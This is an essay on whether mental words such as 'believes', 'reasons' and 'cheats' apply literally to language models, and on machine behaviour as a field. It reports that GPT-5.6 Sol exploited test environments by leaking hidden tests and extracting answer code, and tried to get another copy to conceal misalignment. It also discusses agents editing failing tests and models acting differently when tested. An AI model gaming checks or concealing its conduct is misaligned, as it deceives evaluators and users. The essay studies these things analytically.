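Here *v* is the strength of the evidence. The subject chooses one option when *x* reaches *a*, and the other when it reaches −*a*. If *v* is small, *x* takes longer to reach a limit and more often reaches the wrong one, so the model predicts that hard choices will be slow and often mistaken. Scientists applied this model to people and later to fruit flies. In *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the book, Smortchkova reconstructs Figdor's inference that if the same model explains both people and flies, it is simpler to suppose that its terms refer to the same thing in both.

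Figdor compares this to the effect of the periodic table on our words for substances. People could once identify gold only by features such as its colour and weight. Chemists now have a criterion that doesn't depend on how gold looks to us. Figdor thinks psychological words are undergoing a similar change, after which human decisions will be one case of deciding and no longer the standard for it.

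Her cases are organisms and their parts, but her argument extends to some programs. Another of her examples is the temporal difference model, which neuroscientists use to describe neurons in terms of expectation and surprise. DQN computes a temporal difference error as it learns to play Atari games. If "expects" is literal for neurons because the equation fits them, it seems it should also be literal for a program that actually calculates the equation.

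Her evidence gives less support to "believes the test passed", because someone would first have to supply a model of belief that fits both people and language models. Smortchkova raises a more general difficulty. The equations simplify what people do when they decide, so "decide" may have become a technical term before anyone applied it to flies. A fly could then decide in the scientist's sense but not in the everyday sense.

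In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor challenges people who think mental terms have a technical meaning when applied to non-humans to say how that meaning differs from the ordinary one. Some of them hold that when scientists say flies "decide", the word refers only to behaviour, while others think it refers to a weakened version of what people do. She objects that they have given no independent reason to treat what we ordinarily associate with human deciding as essential to deciding. They can't appeal to the intentional stance either, because Dennett adopts it towards people as well as flies.

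This is a fair challenge, but answering it doesn't require assuming that the human version is superior, because two capacities can differ without one being a lesser form of the other. If a language model's confidence differs from a person's in ways that matter for prediction, that is a reason to give it a different name.

Researchers who study confidence say fairly precisely what they are measuring. Someone who is 95% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* has what philosophers call a credence of 0.95. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute such credences to models generally mean it literally. Saying that a model has this credence can't be shorthand for giving the probability of a next token, because the credence is about who directed a film.

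A model's "confidence" also means more than that researchers can get useful probabilities out of it. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the things she considers 80% likely turn out to be true. Researchers who want honest models worry that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. They couldn't have this worry if by "confidence" they meant only giving well-calibrated answers.

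Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that the usual methods would measure them. One method is to put the same question to a model 100 times. If 95 answers name Fincher, the researchers infer a confidence of about 95%. But the spread of answers depends on a setting called temperature. The network gives each token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

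*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

Here *x*ₖ is the score of token *k*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 0 and the other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of "yes" is 0.98 if *T* is 0.5, 0.88 if *T* is 1 and 0.73 if *T* is 2. The user chooses *T*, so these can't all be the model's confidence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, but even then they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers match the strength of a belief.

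Researchers can also read the probability of "yes" directly from the network, but they then have to decide what to do with the probabilities of "sure", "perhaps" and "probably". If "yes" gets 0.70 and "probably" gets 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of confidence. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change the result.

A researcher can avoid these doubts by defining confidence as the model's probability of answering "yes" at a temperature of 1. Her measurements are then correct by definition, but she can no longer conclude that a model that reports this number is being honest about how sure it is.

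### The case against it

Some philosophers think the literal reading is a conceptual mistake rather than an empirical one. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations. On this view, better detection could not show that a stone is in pain, because nothing a stone does would count as expressing pain and so the word has no use there.

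Wittgenstein's remark is about sensations, and belief may require less. It also doesn't exclude every machine, because it allows for things that behave like human beings. A chatbot behaves like one in conversation but in little else, and Wittgenstein doesn't say how much resemblance is enough. García Rodríguez (2020) points out in *Cognition beyond the human domain* that people ordinarily use psychological words for birds and whales too, so the resemblance can be fairly distant.

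The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker also base the use of psychological words on human behaviour. They accuse some neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of applying a word to a part when it belongs only to the whole. A woman may vote by raising her hand, but her hand doesn't vote. They think it is just as wrong to say that part of her brain decides or believes something.

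Figdor replies that scientists' models succeed for parts as well as wholes, and that human behaviour is not the main criterion for these words. She also sees nothing wrong with using the same word at several levels. Planets and atoms both rotate, and physicists don't have to explain the rotation of large things by something other than rotation. Smortchkova offers colour as a counterexample, since physicists arguably explain it by how objects reflect light. She suggests deciding case by case which kind of explanation a psychological capacity needs.

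Bennett and Hacker's charge is a good reason not to say that the coding agent's weights believe the test passed, but a weaker reason not to say that the whole run does.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, also insists on distinguishing the network from the system around it. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She then gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering program. It would be natural for her to say that both knew the answer.

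But Bob understands that Alice wants to know something, and he could check his answer on a map. The network inside BOT only computes which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. As Shanahan points out, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know that twinkle twinkle little.

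He accepts that a whole system could have beliefs, but not one as simple as BOT, which can't revise what it says in light of evidence from the world it shares with us. He doesn't object to using "knows" as shorthand.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan follows Wittgenstein in asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he avoids claims about what a model "really" is. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he was saying a language model can't have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor. He thinks the word belongs in situations such as one person asking whether a pot is full of water and another walking over, looking in and reporting back. A simple chatbot can't do this. Systems that process images, run code or control a robot come progressively closer, and the word needs fewer caveats when applied to them.

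By this standard, "the model believes the test passed" is easier to defend than "BOT knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda". The coding agent can run the test, read the result and change what it does next, which is much like looking into the pot. Shanahan's view doesn't fit neatly into any of the four readings, because he treats full-blooded use of the word as a matter of degree.

Shanahan argued in the 2022 paper that further training leaves the network as a slightly skewed model of human text. This claim is now outdated because it poorly describes training that rewards code for passing tests.

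### Which words need most care

Writers on AI don't need to avoid every psychological word. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, point out that "memory" has separate histories in computing and psychology, so people are unlikely to confuse its two senses. They also see little reason to object to "learning" and "behavior", which are very broad and common to both fields. They are concerned about what they call rich psychological terms, such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind".

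Psychologists developed standards of evidence for these terms over decades. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Researchers soon realised that an animal could pass the tests by following a rule about behaviour, such as that others will go to the container where they saw food being placed. They designed new experiments to distinguish between the two explanations. An AI researcher who says that a program has a theory of mind because it passes the old tests is ignoring that work.

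Shevlin and Halina praise research that takes it into account. Their example is ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict the movements of simple agents on a grid and passed a false-belief test. Psychologists would say that ToMnet predicted behaviour without attributing mental states to anyone. That makes the result more interesting, because it shows that a system can pass such a test just by predicting behaviour.

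Rich terms can also have moral and legal implications. If a paper describes a program as an "intrinsically motivated agent", readers may infer that it has desires or bears responsibility for what it does. Familiar words can also hide what is new about a machine. When Shevlin and Halina wrote, image-recognition systems outperformed people on many medical images but misread specially altered pictures in ways that had no clear parallel in human vision. A new word might describe this mixture of strengths and weaknesses better than "perception". Shevlin and Halina note that psychologists invented the terms "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning", which are now part of everyday speech.

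They also wrote in 2019 that few people in AI would literally attribute beliefs to machines. If Keeling and Street are right about confidence, we could no longer safely assume that in 2024.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) recounts Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics", the hopeful names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs. McDermott told them to rename such a part G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

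Anthropic's researchers found a "desperate" pattern in Claude. If we renamed it G0034, the evidence linking it to stories of desperate characters, repeated failure and cheating would not change, and would still be a reason to connect the pattern with desperation. Anyone who also assumed that the model felt awful needs other evidence for that, as the researchers warned by using the qualifier "functional".

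### Using two meanings at once

Most words have several related meanings, which is usually harmless. LaCroix and colleagues use the term "strategic polysemy" for cases where speakers benefit from one meaning and can retreat to another. They coined "glosslighting" for a form they think is common in AI, in which a speaker uses a technical term in a way that suggests its familiar meaning but can deny having meant that. It counts as glosslighting even if the speaker doesn't intend to mislead anyone, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable.

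One of their examples is "reasoning". In a well-known paper, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that models solve more problems if the prompt contains examples with the intermediate steps written out. They called these steps a "chain of thought" and explicitly left open whether the network was actually reasoning. But their title states that the method "elicits reasoning". People who read only the title will conclude that models reason, and defenders of the title can answer objections by pointing to the caveat.

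The evidence supports some meanings of "the model reasons" better than others. Shanahan thinks it is harder to settle whether a model reasons than whether it has beliefs, because logic works regardless of subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever these words mean. So a model's lack of contact with the world does not count against saying that it reasons.

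Shanahan doubts the process because a model can print a valid argument without having reached its conclusion by those steps. He would fully trust its arguments only if researchers found a mechanism inside it that followed the logic. Wei and colleagues' results are good evidence that writing out the steps helps, but they don't establish that each step leads to the next in the way the text suggests.

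"Introspection" also has a technical sense. By one definition, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model can't work out, even from the first model's training data. This sensibly excludes models that only repeat what they have read. But in everyday use, introspection means examining one's own thoughts or feelings, and a model could meet the definition without doing that. A laptop that displays its battery level reports an internal fact that nobody could work out from its design, but we don't say that it introspects.

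Researchers sometimes add a footnote to rule out the everyday meaning of mental terms. LaCroix and colleagues quote one in which Li Ji-An and colleagues say they use words such as "thought" and "deception" about language models without implying consciousness or equivalence with people. Keeling and Street claim that researchers speak literally, with some exceptions, and this footnote is one of them. LaCroix and colleagues think such footnotes don't excuse a misleading choice of words.

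Critics of glosslighting are right that a caveat deep in a paper does little for someone who sees only the headline. But almost any familiar word will foreseeably mislead somebody, so a researcher can't decide which words to give up on that basis alone. She also has to consider what each word contributes. A charge of glosslighting criticizes how people present a claim, and doesn't show that models can't reason or introspect.

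### What plainer words cost

LaCroix and colleagues list replacement terms for researchers to use when they talk to journalists and policymakers. Some are useful, such as their description of an agent as a model in a control loop with memory, tools and a way of choosing tasks, which is much more informative than the word "agent".

Other replacements are no more neutral than the original words. For "introspection", the list says that a model doesn't access its internal states and only produces text resembling descriptions of them. Experiments on introspection are supposed to find out whether that is true. For "hallucination", the list gives "output divergence from training distribution", but LaCroix and colleagues say elsewhere that a made-up citation is a statistically likely sequence given the training distribution. The two descriptions seem to conflict, and neither mentions what matters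 to the user, that the cited work doesn't exist.

Avoiding mental words also makes prediction harder. Shanahan contrasts saying that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of" with saying that its weights predispose it to produce a certain string in response to another. The second description covers only one prompt, while a listener can use the first to predict that ChatGPT will include the paper in a biography and mention it when asked about the person's research.

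If someone says that a coding agent believes the test passed, we expect the agent to stop editing, start the next task and answer "yes" if asked whether the test passed. A researcher who doesn't want to say "believes" could write that the run contains a record of a pass and that the later commands are consistent with this record. This is longer but preserves most of the predictions, and it would suit a technical report. In conversation, the mental word is often worth the risk if the speaker can say which predictions she is making.

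### When the label affects the score

Sometimes a number depends on how people apply a word. In June 2026, the testing organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model can run.

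METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored runs that involved cheating.

| Treatment of runs classed as cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
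|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task in four attempts, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we leave out the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. So the model succeeds at the 16-hour task at least half the time only if we leave out those attempts or count them as successes.

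METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and counting those attempts as successes gave a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests.

All three calculations would have given the same results if METR had called these runs "G0034" instead of "cheating", because they depend on which runs belong to the class and how those runs are scored. But the word can affect which calculation people prefer, since most of us would fail a student who cheated, while many would give credit for an "unexpected solution".

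In its ordinary sense, cheating requires intent. A chess player who makes an illegal move because she has forgotten how a knight moves has not cheated. METR's definition, like that of *ImpossibleBench*, doesn't require intent. It covers any run in which the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task doesn't allow. "GPT-5.6 Sol cheated" can therefore be true in METR's sense even if the model had no intent. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

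This is a good definition for measuring ability. A model that finds the answer by accident has shown no more programming skill than one that went looking for it, so neither run should count as solving the task. Intention matters much more to someone deciding whether to trust the model. Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, uses "cheats" without the definition, so readers may well assume the model meant to break the rules. eWeek's phrase "behavior classified as cheating" is more careful.

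METR's report also goes beyond its definition when it says that the model concealed misbehaviour. People can break a rule without knowing it, but concealing something normally involves trying to keep others from finding out. The scores provide no evidence of that. METR does mention incidents reported by OpenAI, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. An explicit instruction to hide something is better evidence of an aim than an exploited bug.

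## Whether machine behaviour is a category of its own

People who argue over whether GPT-5.6 Sol "cheated" are comparing a machine with a person who breaks the rules. Researchers could instead study machine behaviour in its own right, much as zoologists study animals, without using people as the standard. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed such a field in *Machine behaviour* (*Nature*, 2019).

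They started from Herbert Simon's 1969 question of whether there could be a science of artificial objects as there is of natural ones. Their field would treat intelligent machines as "a class of actors" with their own patterns of behaviour, and not simply as products of engineering. An engineer wants to know whether a driverless car copes with bad weather, while someone studying its behaviour might ask how aggressively it overtakes, or how it divides risk between its passengers and pedestrians.

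It is unclear how much novelty Rahwan and his colleagues were claiming. The accepted manuscript of their paper refers to "a new class of actors", but the printed version omits "new". Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (2019) that they had labelled a field rather than invented one.

### Reasons for studying machines from outside

The code that defines and trains a network can be short, but the trained network is too complicated for even its makers to interpret. Companies also keep their code and data secret, so outsiders can often observe only inputs and outputs. Having the code may not help much, because what a program does also depends on what it encounters, including other programs. Rahwan and colleagues add that the people who study these systems are mostly the people who built them, who are rarely trained in behavioural experiments and tend to measure how well a system does its job, which leaves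 out much of what it does.

The study of machine behaviour can include examining a machine's internal mechanisms. An essay in *Nautilus* says the field need not appeal to them, which sounds like methodological behaviourism. The *Nature* paper is less strict and compares the field to ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, which draws on physiology as well as observation. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), applies the proposal to language models and treats observing them as a complement to examining their internal workings.

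Rahwan and colleagues distinguish three scales for studying machine behaviour. With single machines, a researcher can compare one system under several conditions or several systems under the same condition. With collectives, she studies how machines affect each other. Trading programs, for example, react to one another faster than any human trader can, and their interactions have contributed to sudden market crashes. The largest scale includes people. A recommendation program learns from customers' choices, and its recommendations change the later choices it learns from.

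### Tinbergen's four questions about one agent

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any piece of animal behaviour. We can ask what triggers and produces a bird's song (mechanism), how the individual bird came to sing it (development), what singing does for the bird (function) and how the song arose in the history of the species (evolution). The answers are compatible. A song can depend on both learning and evolutionary history, and a full explanation includes both.

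Rahwan and colleagues ask the same questions about machines. The coding agent that edits a failing test shows how well each one transfers.

Mechanism transfers most easily. The failed test triggers the edit, and the network's computations produce the command. But Rahwan and colleagues point out that a mechanism depends on the surroundings as well as the algorithm. How a driverless car overtakes depends partly on the accuracy of its steering. Similarly, the agent can edit the test only because the surrounding software lets it write to that file. If someone makes the file read-only, the edits stop, although the network is unchanged.

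The question about development is how the agent acquired the habit. It may come from human writing, from people's ratings or from rewards for passing tests. Each young bird develops separately from its siblings, but thousands of running copies of the agent share one course of training, which ended before any of them started. A researcher who observes a thousand runs therefore has plenty of evidence about what this training produced, but very little about what similar training would usually produce.

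Function changes more when applied to machines. A hunting technique has a function for an animal if it helps the animal survive and reproduce. For machines, Rahwan and colleagues replace this with usefulness to human stakeholders. Developers copy what succeeds, and success depends on the companies, hospitals and governments that build or use the machines. The edited test harms the user, who wanted a working program, but it may benefit the developer for a while if customers see that the tests pass and keep paying. This commercial selection can also work against selection in training, which may reward an edit that later loses the developer a customer.

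Machines aren't the only systems that benefit someone outside them, however. Farmers have bred dairy cows to give far more milk than a calf needs, and the extra benefits farmers and their customers. Biologists still don't need a separate science for cows.

Some features of organisms make sense only as leftovers from evolution. The human hand, for example, has its particular bones because it evolved from a fin. Engineers also reuse old designs. Language models have trouble counting letters partly because they receive text in tokens, which developers have carried over from one generation of models to the next. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) turns Tinbergen's question about evolution into one about the incentives that may have shaped the dominant models. For coding agents, one such incentive could be the popularity of benchmarks that count only whether the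 tests pass.

Inheritance works very differently in machines and animals. Most animals inherit once, from two parents. A developer can take code from one project and training data from another, or work out a rival's trading strategy by watching its trades, although patents and privacy laws limit this. She can also start a new model from an old one's weights, so that it begins with everything the old one learned, whereas a bird can't pass on a learned song in the egg.

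Software updates are the hardest case for Tinbergen's scheme. Rahwan and colleagues mention them under development, as a way for a machine to acquire new behaviour after it is sold, and again under evolution, where a single "mutation" can spread at once to millions of driverless cars. Both descriptions are reasonable, because each car acquires new behaviour during its working life and the whole fleet replaces one trait with another. An update does both in a single event, whereas in animals these are separate processes and the second usually takes many generations. The distinction between development and evolution therefore doesn't separate two causes of the cars' new behaviour.

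### Whether it has its own method

Someone who calls machine behaviour a category of its own may mean that it needs its own methods, that the machines form a kind with its own regularities, or that it needs its own vocabulary. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Lanovaz, for example, wants to make the study of machine behaviour a fifth domain of behaviour analysis, the tradition that Skinner founded, but he would describe machines in the terms that the tradition already uses.

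Rahwan and colleagues (2019) recommend randomised experiments, population statistics and causal inference from observation, all of which come from existing sciences. More recent proposals borrow further methods. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that the 2019 paper did not discuss revealed preference, the economists' method of inferring what people value from what they choose.

Suppose a language model plays a game in which it can keep $10, or keep $6 and give a partner $8. If it gives its partner's money a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1 − *w*, it should share only if:

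6(1 − *w*) + 8*w* > 10(1 − *w*)

This is true if *w* is greater than 1/3. Suppose the model does share, but refuses to keep $8 and give the partner $1. The same calculation shows that *w* must be less than 2/3. We can now predict that the model will give up $1 to get its partner $3, which requires a *w* above 1/4, but won't give up $3 to get its partner $1, which requires a *w* above 3/4.

The weight is an as-if description that summarises the model's choices without explaining how the model reached them. *AI Behavioral Science* warns that it may hold only for the prompts and situations the researchers tried.

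Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give a different argument for behavioural tests, that two systems can get the same result in different ways. In one of their examples, two agents have to fix a bug and are judged only on whether the tests pass. Both get full marks, although one hard-codes answers for the failing cases and the other repairs the general fault.

They state the problem formally. Let π_A and π_B be the two agents' policies, meaning the ways they choose what to do. *M* is the usual score, and φ is the property we care about, such as whether an agent's repairs are general. If *M*(π_A) = *M*(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), the score can't tell us about the property. A behavioural test adds a further measure *B*, calculated from the record of what each agent did, so that:

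φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ *B*(π_A) ≠ *B*(π_B)

For the two repairs, *B* might describe the size and structure of the changes to the code. The condition is too easy to meet, though. If *B* is a record of everything an agent does, it will differ whenever the property does, but that doesn't reveal which differences matter. A useful test must also give similar results for agents that share the property.

Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is older than language models. In one earlier study, a simple controller that moved a robot's legs in a fixed rhythm was competitive with trained networks on standard walking tasks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the networks did much worse, but the simple controller kept working because it didn't use the sensors. The walking scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

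Their own work on shopping agents uses a similar experiment. Software intercepts a web page before the agent receives it and changes one thing, such as a price or a customer rating, so any consistent change in the agent's choices must be due to that alteration. They report that leading agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every signal tested. Psychologists would recognise the design, although they could rarely control a person's surroundings so completely.

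Machines do create some unusual measurement problems, and *AI Behavioral Science* lists several. The same prompt can produce different outputs, so a researcher should report how often each occurs, for example that a model shared the money in 60 of 100 runs, rather than just say that it shares. Results can also change with the wording of the prompt, and testers can try many more wordings on a model than on a person. A company can also update or withdraw a model between tests without telling the tester, so a finding may be true only of the version available at the time.

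These are good reasons for special rules about how to run and report experiments, but they don't show that machine behaviour is a separate category. Research on infants also needs special techniques, because infants can't follow instructions, but it is still psychology.

### Whether the machines form a kind

Here, a class of things counts as a kind if knowing that something belongs to it lets us predict a good deal about it. Rahwan and colleagues make this standard hard to meet by using "AI agents" for "both complex and simple algorithms used to make decisions", which puts a shop's rule to charge 1% less than its cheapest rival in the same class as a language model. Rahwan's web page *Machine Behavior* also groups subjects that probably don't follow the same laws. It lists a paper about language models contaminating online surveys and another that uses the theory of computation to argue that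 nobody could contain a superintelligence.

Breadth alone doesn't make a category useless. Animal behaviour includes both sponges pumping water and chimpanzees forming alliances, but animals share an ancestry, and all four of Tinbergen's questions have substantial answers even for simple animals. For the pricing rule, the questions about mechanism and development have trivial answers, since the mechanism is the rule itself and the development was someone typing it in.

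Simple rules can still do surprising things together. Suppose one shop always charges 1% less than a second shop, and the second always charges 25% more than the first. Every time both shops update their prices, the first shop's price is multiplied by:

0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375

If the price starts at $20, it will be about $12,000 after thirty rounds. Neither shopkeeper wanted this, and neither could have discovered it by studying only her own rule. This is a good reason to study collectives. It doesn't show that pricing rules and language models are alike, since anyone who knows both rules can work out the result by multiplication, and two people who kept following the same rules would produce it too.

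There is better evidence that language models form a kind of their own. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes CogBench, a set of seven psychological experiments that yields ten measures. Its developers tested 35 language models with it. A model's size and its further training by reinforcement significantly affected how well it did and how closely it resembled people. In another study that Zhang and colleagues cite, models with fewer than 40 billion parameters typically guessed on tests of economic rationality. That threshold may not hold for newer models, but a kind should have regularities like these. We can use them to form expectations about an untested language model, but not about a pricing rule.

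Zhang and colleagues describe the 2019 paper and some related work as "largely conceptual or programmatic". Their own survey tries to supply the missing findings, keeping the three scales but concentrating on AI agents. Cherep and colleagues also draw a narrower boundary. They exclude spam filters and credit-scoring models, which turn one input into one output, and include systems whose earlier results influence what they do next. A thermostat would meet that condition, and they exclude it only by also requiring that nobody can fully predict the system's behaviour from its design.

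*AI Behavioral Science* likewise considers a behavioural approach unnecessary for a robot vacuum cleaner, whose behaviour follows from a program that people can inspect, but necessary for language-model agents, whose training and inner workings are hidden. This is a sensible way to choose a method but a poor way to define a kind of behaviour. If a company published the code of a secret pricing program, the program would no longer need behavioural study, although it would behave exactly as before. A trained network is a stronger case for a separate kind because it remains hard to predict even after its developer publishes the weights.

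Biologists have a similar dispute about whether a plant that bends its leaves towards the light is behaving. Those who study plants are more willing to say that it is. They can describe the bending as a slow, coordinated response to the plant's surroundings, while someone who disagrees can say that the plant is merely growing faster on one side. Both accept the same account of how the leaf bends, so they disagree about how far an existing category extends. Neither needs to claim that plants have a separate kind of behaviour with its own laws.

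Yet "plant" is a much more informative word than "algorithm". Plants share ancestors and a way of life. Most are rooted to one spot, which helps explain why they so often respond by growing, whereas an animal would move. We can therefore make reasonable guesses about an unfamiliar plant. If we know only that something is an algorithm for making decisions, we can guess that people can copy it exactly and change all the copies together. That matters for how its behaviour spreads, but it is equally true of a spreadsheet, and we can infer very little from it about what any single copy will do.

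### Between engineering and psychology

A critic can argue that a separate field of machine behaviour would have nothing of its own to study. If "machine behaviour" means any observable change that a machine produces, engineers already study it when they test and monitor their products. If it means strategies, preferences and deception, psychologists already have theories about these and standards of evidence for attributing them.

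Defenders can reply that ethology faced the same choice. In the late nineteenth century, according to Cherep and colleagues, George Romanes studied animals by imagining what he would do in their place. C. Lloyd Morgan objected that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain its behaviour. Jacques Loeb went further and treated animals as little more than automatons driven by stimuli. Romanes extended human psychology to animals and Loeb came close to reducing their behaviour to physiology, but ethology still became a discipline in the 1930s.

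The reply shows that a field can avoid the dilemma, but not that machine behaviour will. Ethologists did more than compromise between Romanes and Loeb. They asked what a behaviour was for and how it had evolved, questions that can't be answered by imagining oneself as a dog or by tracing the dog's reflexes. Machine behaviour would need something similar. Rahwan and colleagues think that computer scientists have made good progress on mechanism and development but have paid less attention to function and evolution, so a new field could add most on those two subjects.

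For example, coding agents from competing companies have cheated on tests. An engineer might trace the cause in one network, and a psychologist might ask whether one agent intended to mislead anybody, but neither would explain why agents from different companies cheat in the same way. The companies may all train on similar tasks and compete on the same benchmarks, or their models may have learned to cheat from the same human code. To find out, a researcher would have to compare many models and their histories, which is much closer to what ethologists do with related species.

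The answer might belong to economics, since the pressure on these products comes from what customers buy. In an example from Rahwan and colleagues, a social media site that maximises engagement may spread false news, but one that doesn't may go out of business. Their field would then be one where several sciences work on the same problem, which is reason enough for conferences and joint projects, whether or not machines are a new class of actors.

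### What a new word would have to predict

Shevlin and Halina suggested new terms for abilities that have no close human parallel. A new term is worth adopting if it leads us to make correct predictions that we would not make using the familiar one.

Suppose a researcher replaces "cheating" with "pass-seeking", which she defines as a tendency to take the available route to a passing test that has the fewest steps. In half of the agent's runs, she tells it that a supervisor will read every change it makes. The tests remain just as easy to edit. People who cheat usually do it less when someone is watching, so "cheating" would lead us to expect fewer edits to the tests in those runs. "Pass-seeking" would lead us to expect no difference, because the shortest route is the same. If the number of edits falls, "cheating" was the more useful term for predicting what the agent does. If it doesn't fall,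 but drops sharply when editing a test takes twenty extra steps, "pass-seeking" has helped us find a pattern that we would have missed by thinking of the behaviour as cheating.

Borrowed terms often do well in such comparisons. People behave differently when they guess what an experiment is about, which psychologists call a demand effect. *AI Behavioral Science* notes that language models trained on human feedback may also behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. A researcher who knows about demand effects already knows to disguise the test.

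In other cases a familiar word is too vague to support many predictions. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Mozikov and colleagues as evidence that emotion influences language models' decisions much as it influences people's, and elsewhere as evidence that many models have emotional tendencies unlike those of humans. Both could be true of different models or different games. But a reader who knows only that models are "influenced by emotion" can't predict which result the next model or game will produce, and a new name for the same loose idea wouldn't help.

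The most promising candidate for a new term is "mode", which *AI Behavioral Science* uses for each of the several patterns of behaviour that one model can show. The paper describes how Betley and colleagues gave a model extra training on one narrow task, after which its answers to unrelated questions also became misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended. "Personality" is a misleading word for what changed, because we expect someone's personality to stay the same through a short training course. "Role" is closer, because people also act differently at home and in court, but we know roughly which situations make a person change roles.

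For "mode" to be more than a label, researchers would have to identify which cues switch a model from one mode to another and which answers change together. They could then use a model's answers to a few questions to predict its answers to many others. If the cues were ones that don't affect people, such as the format of a prompt, researchers relying on terms from human psychology would have had no reason to look for them.
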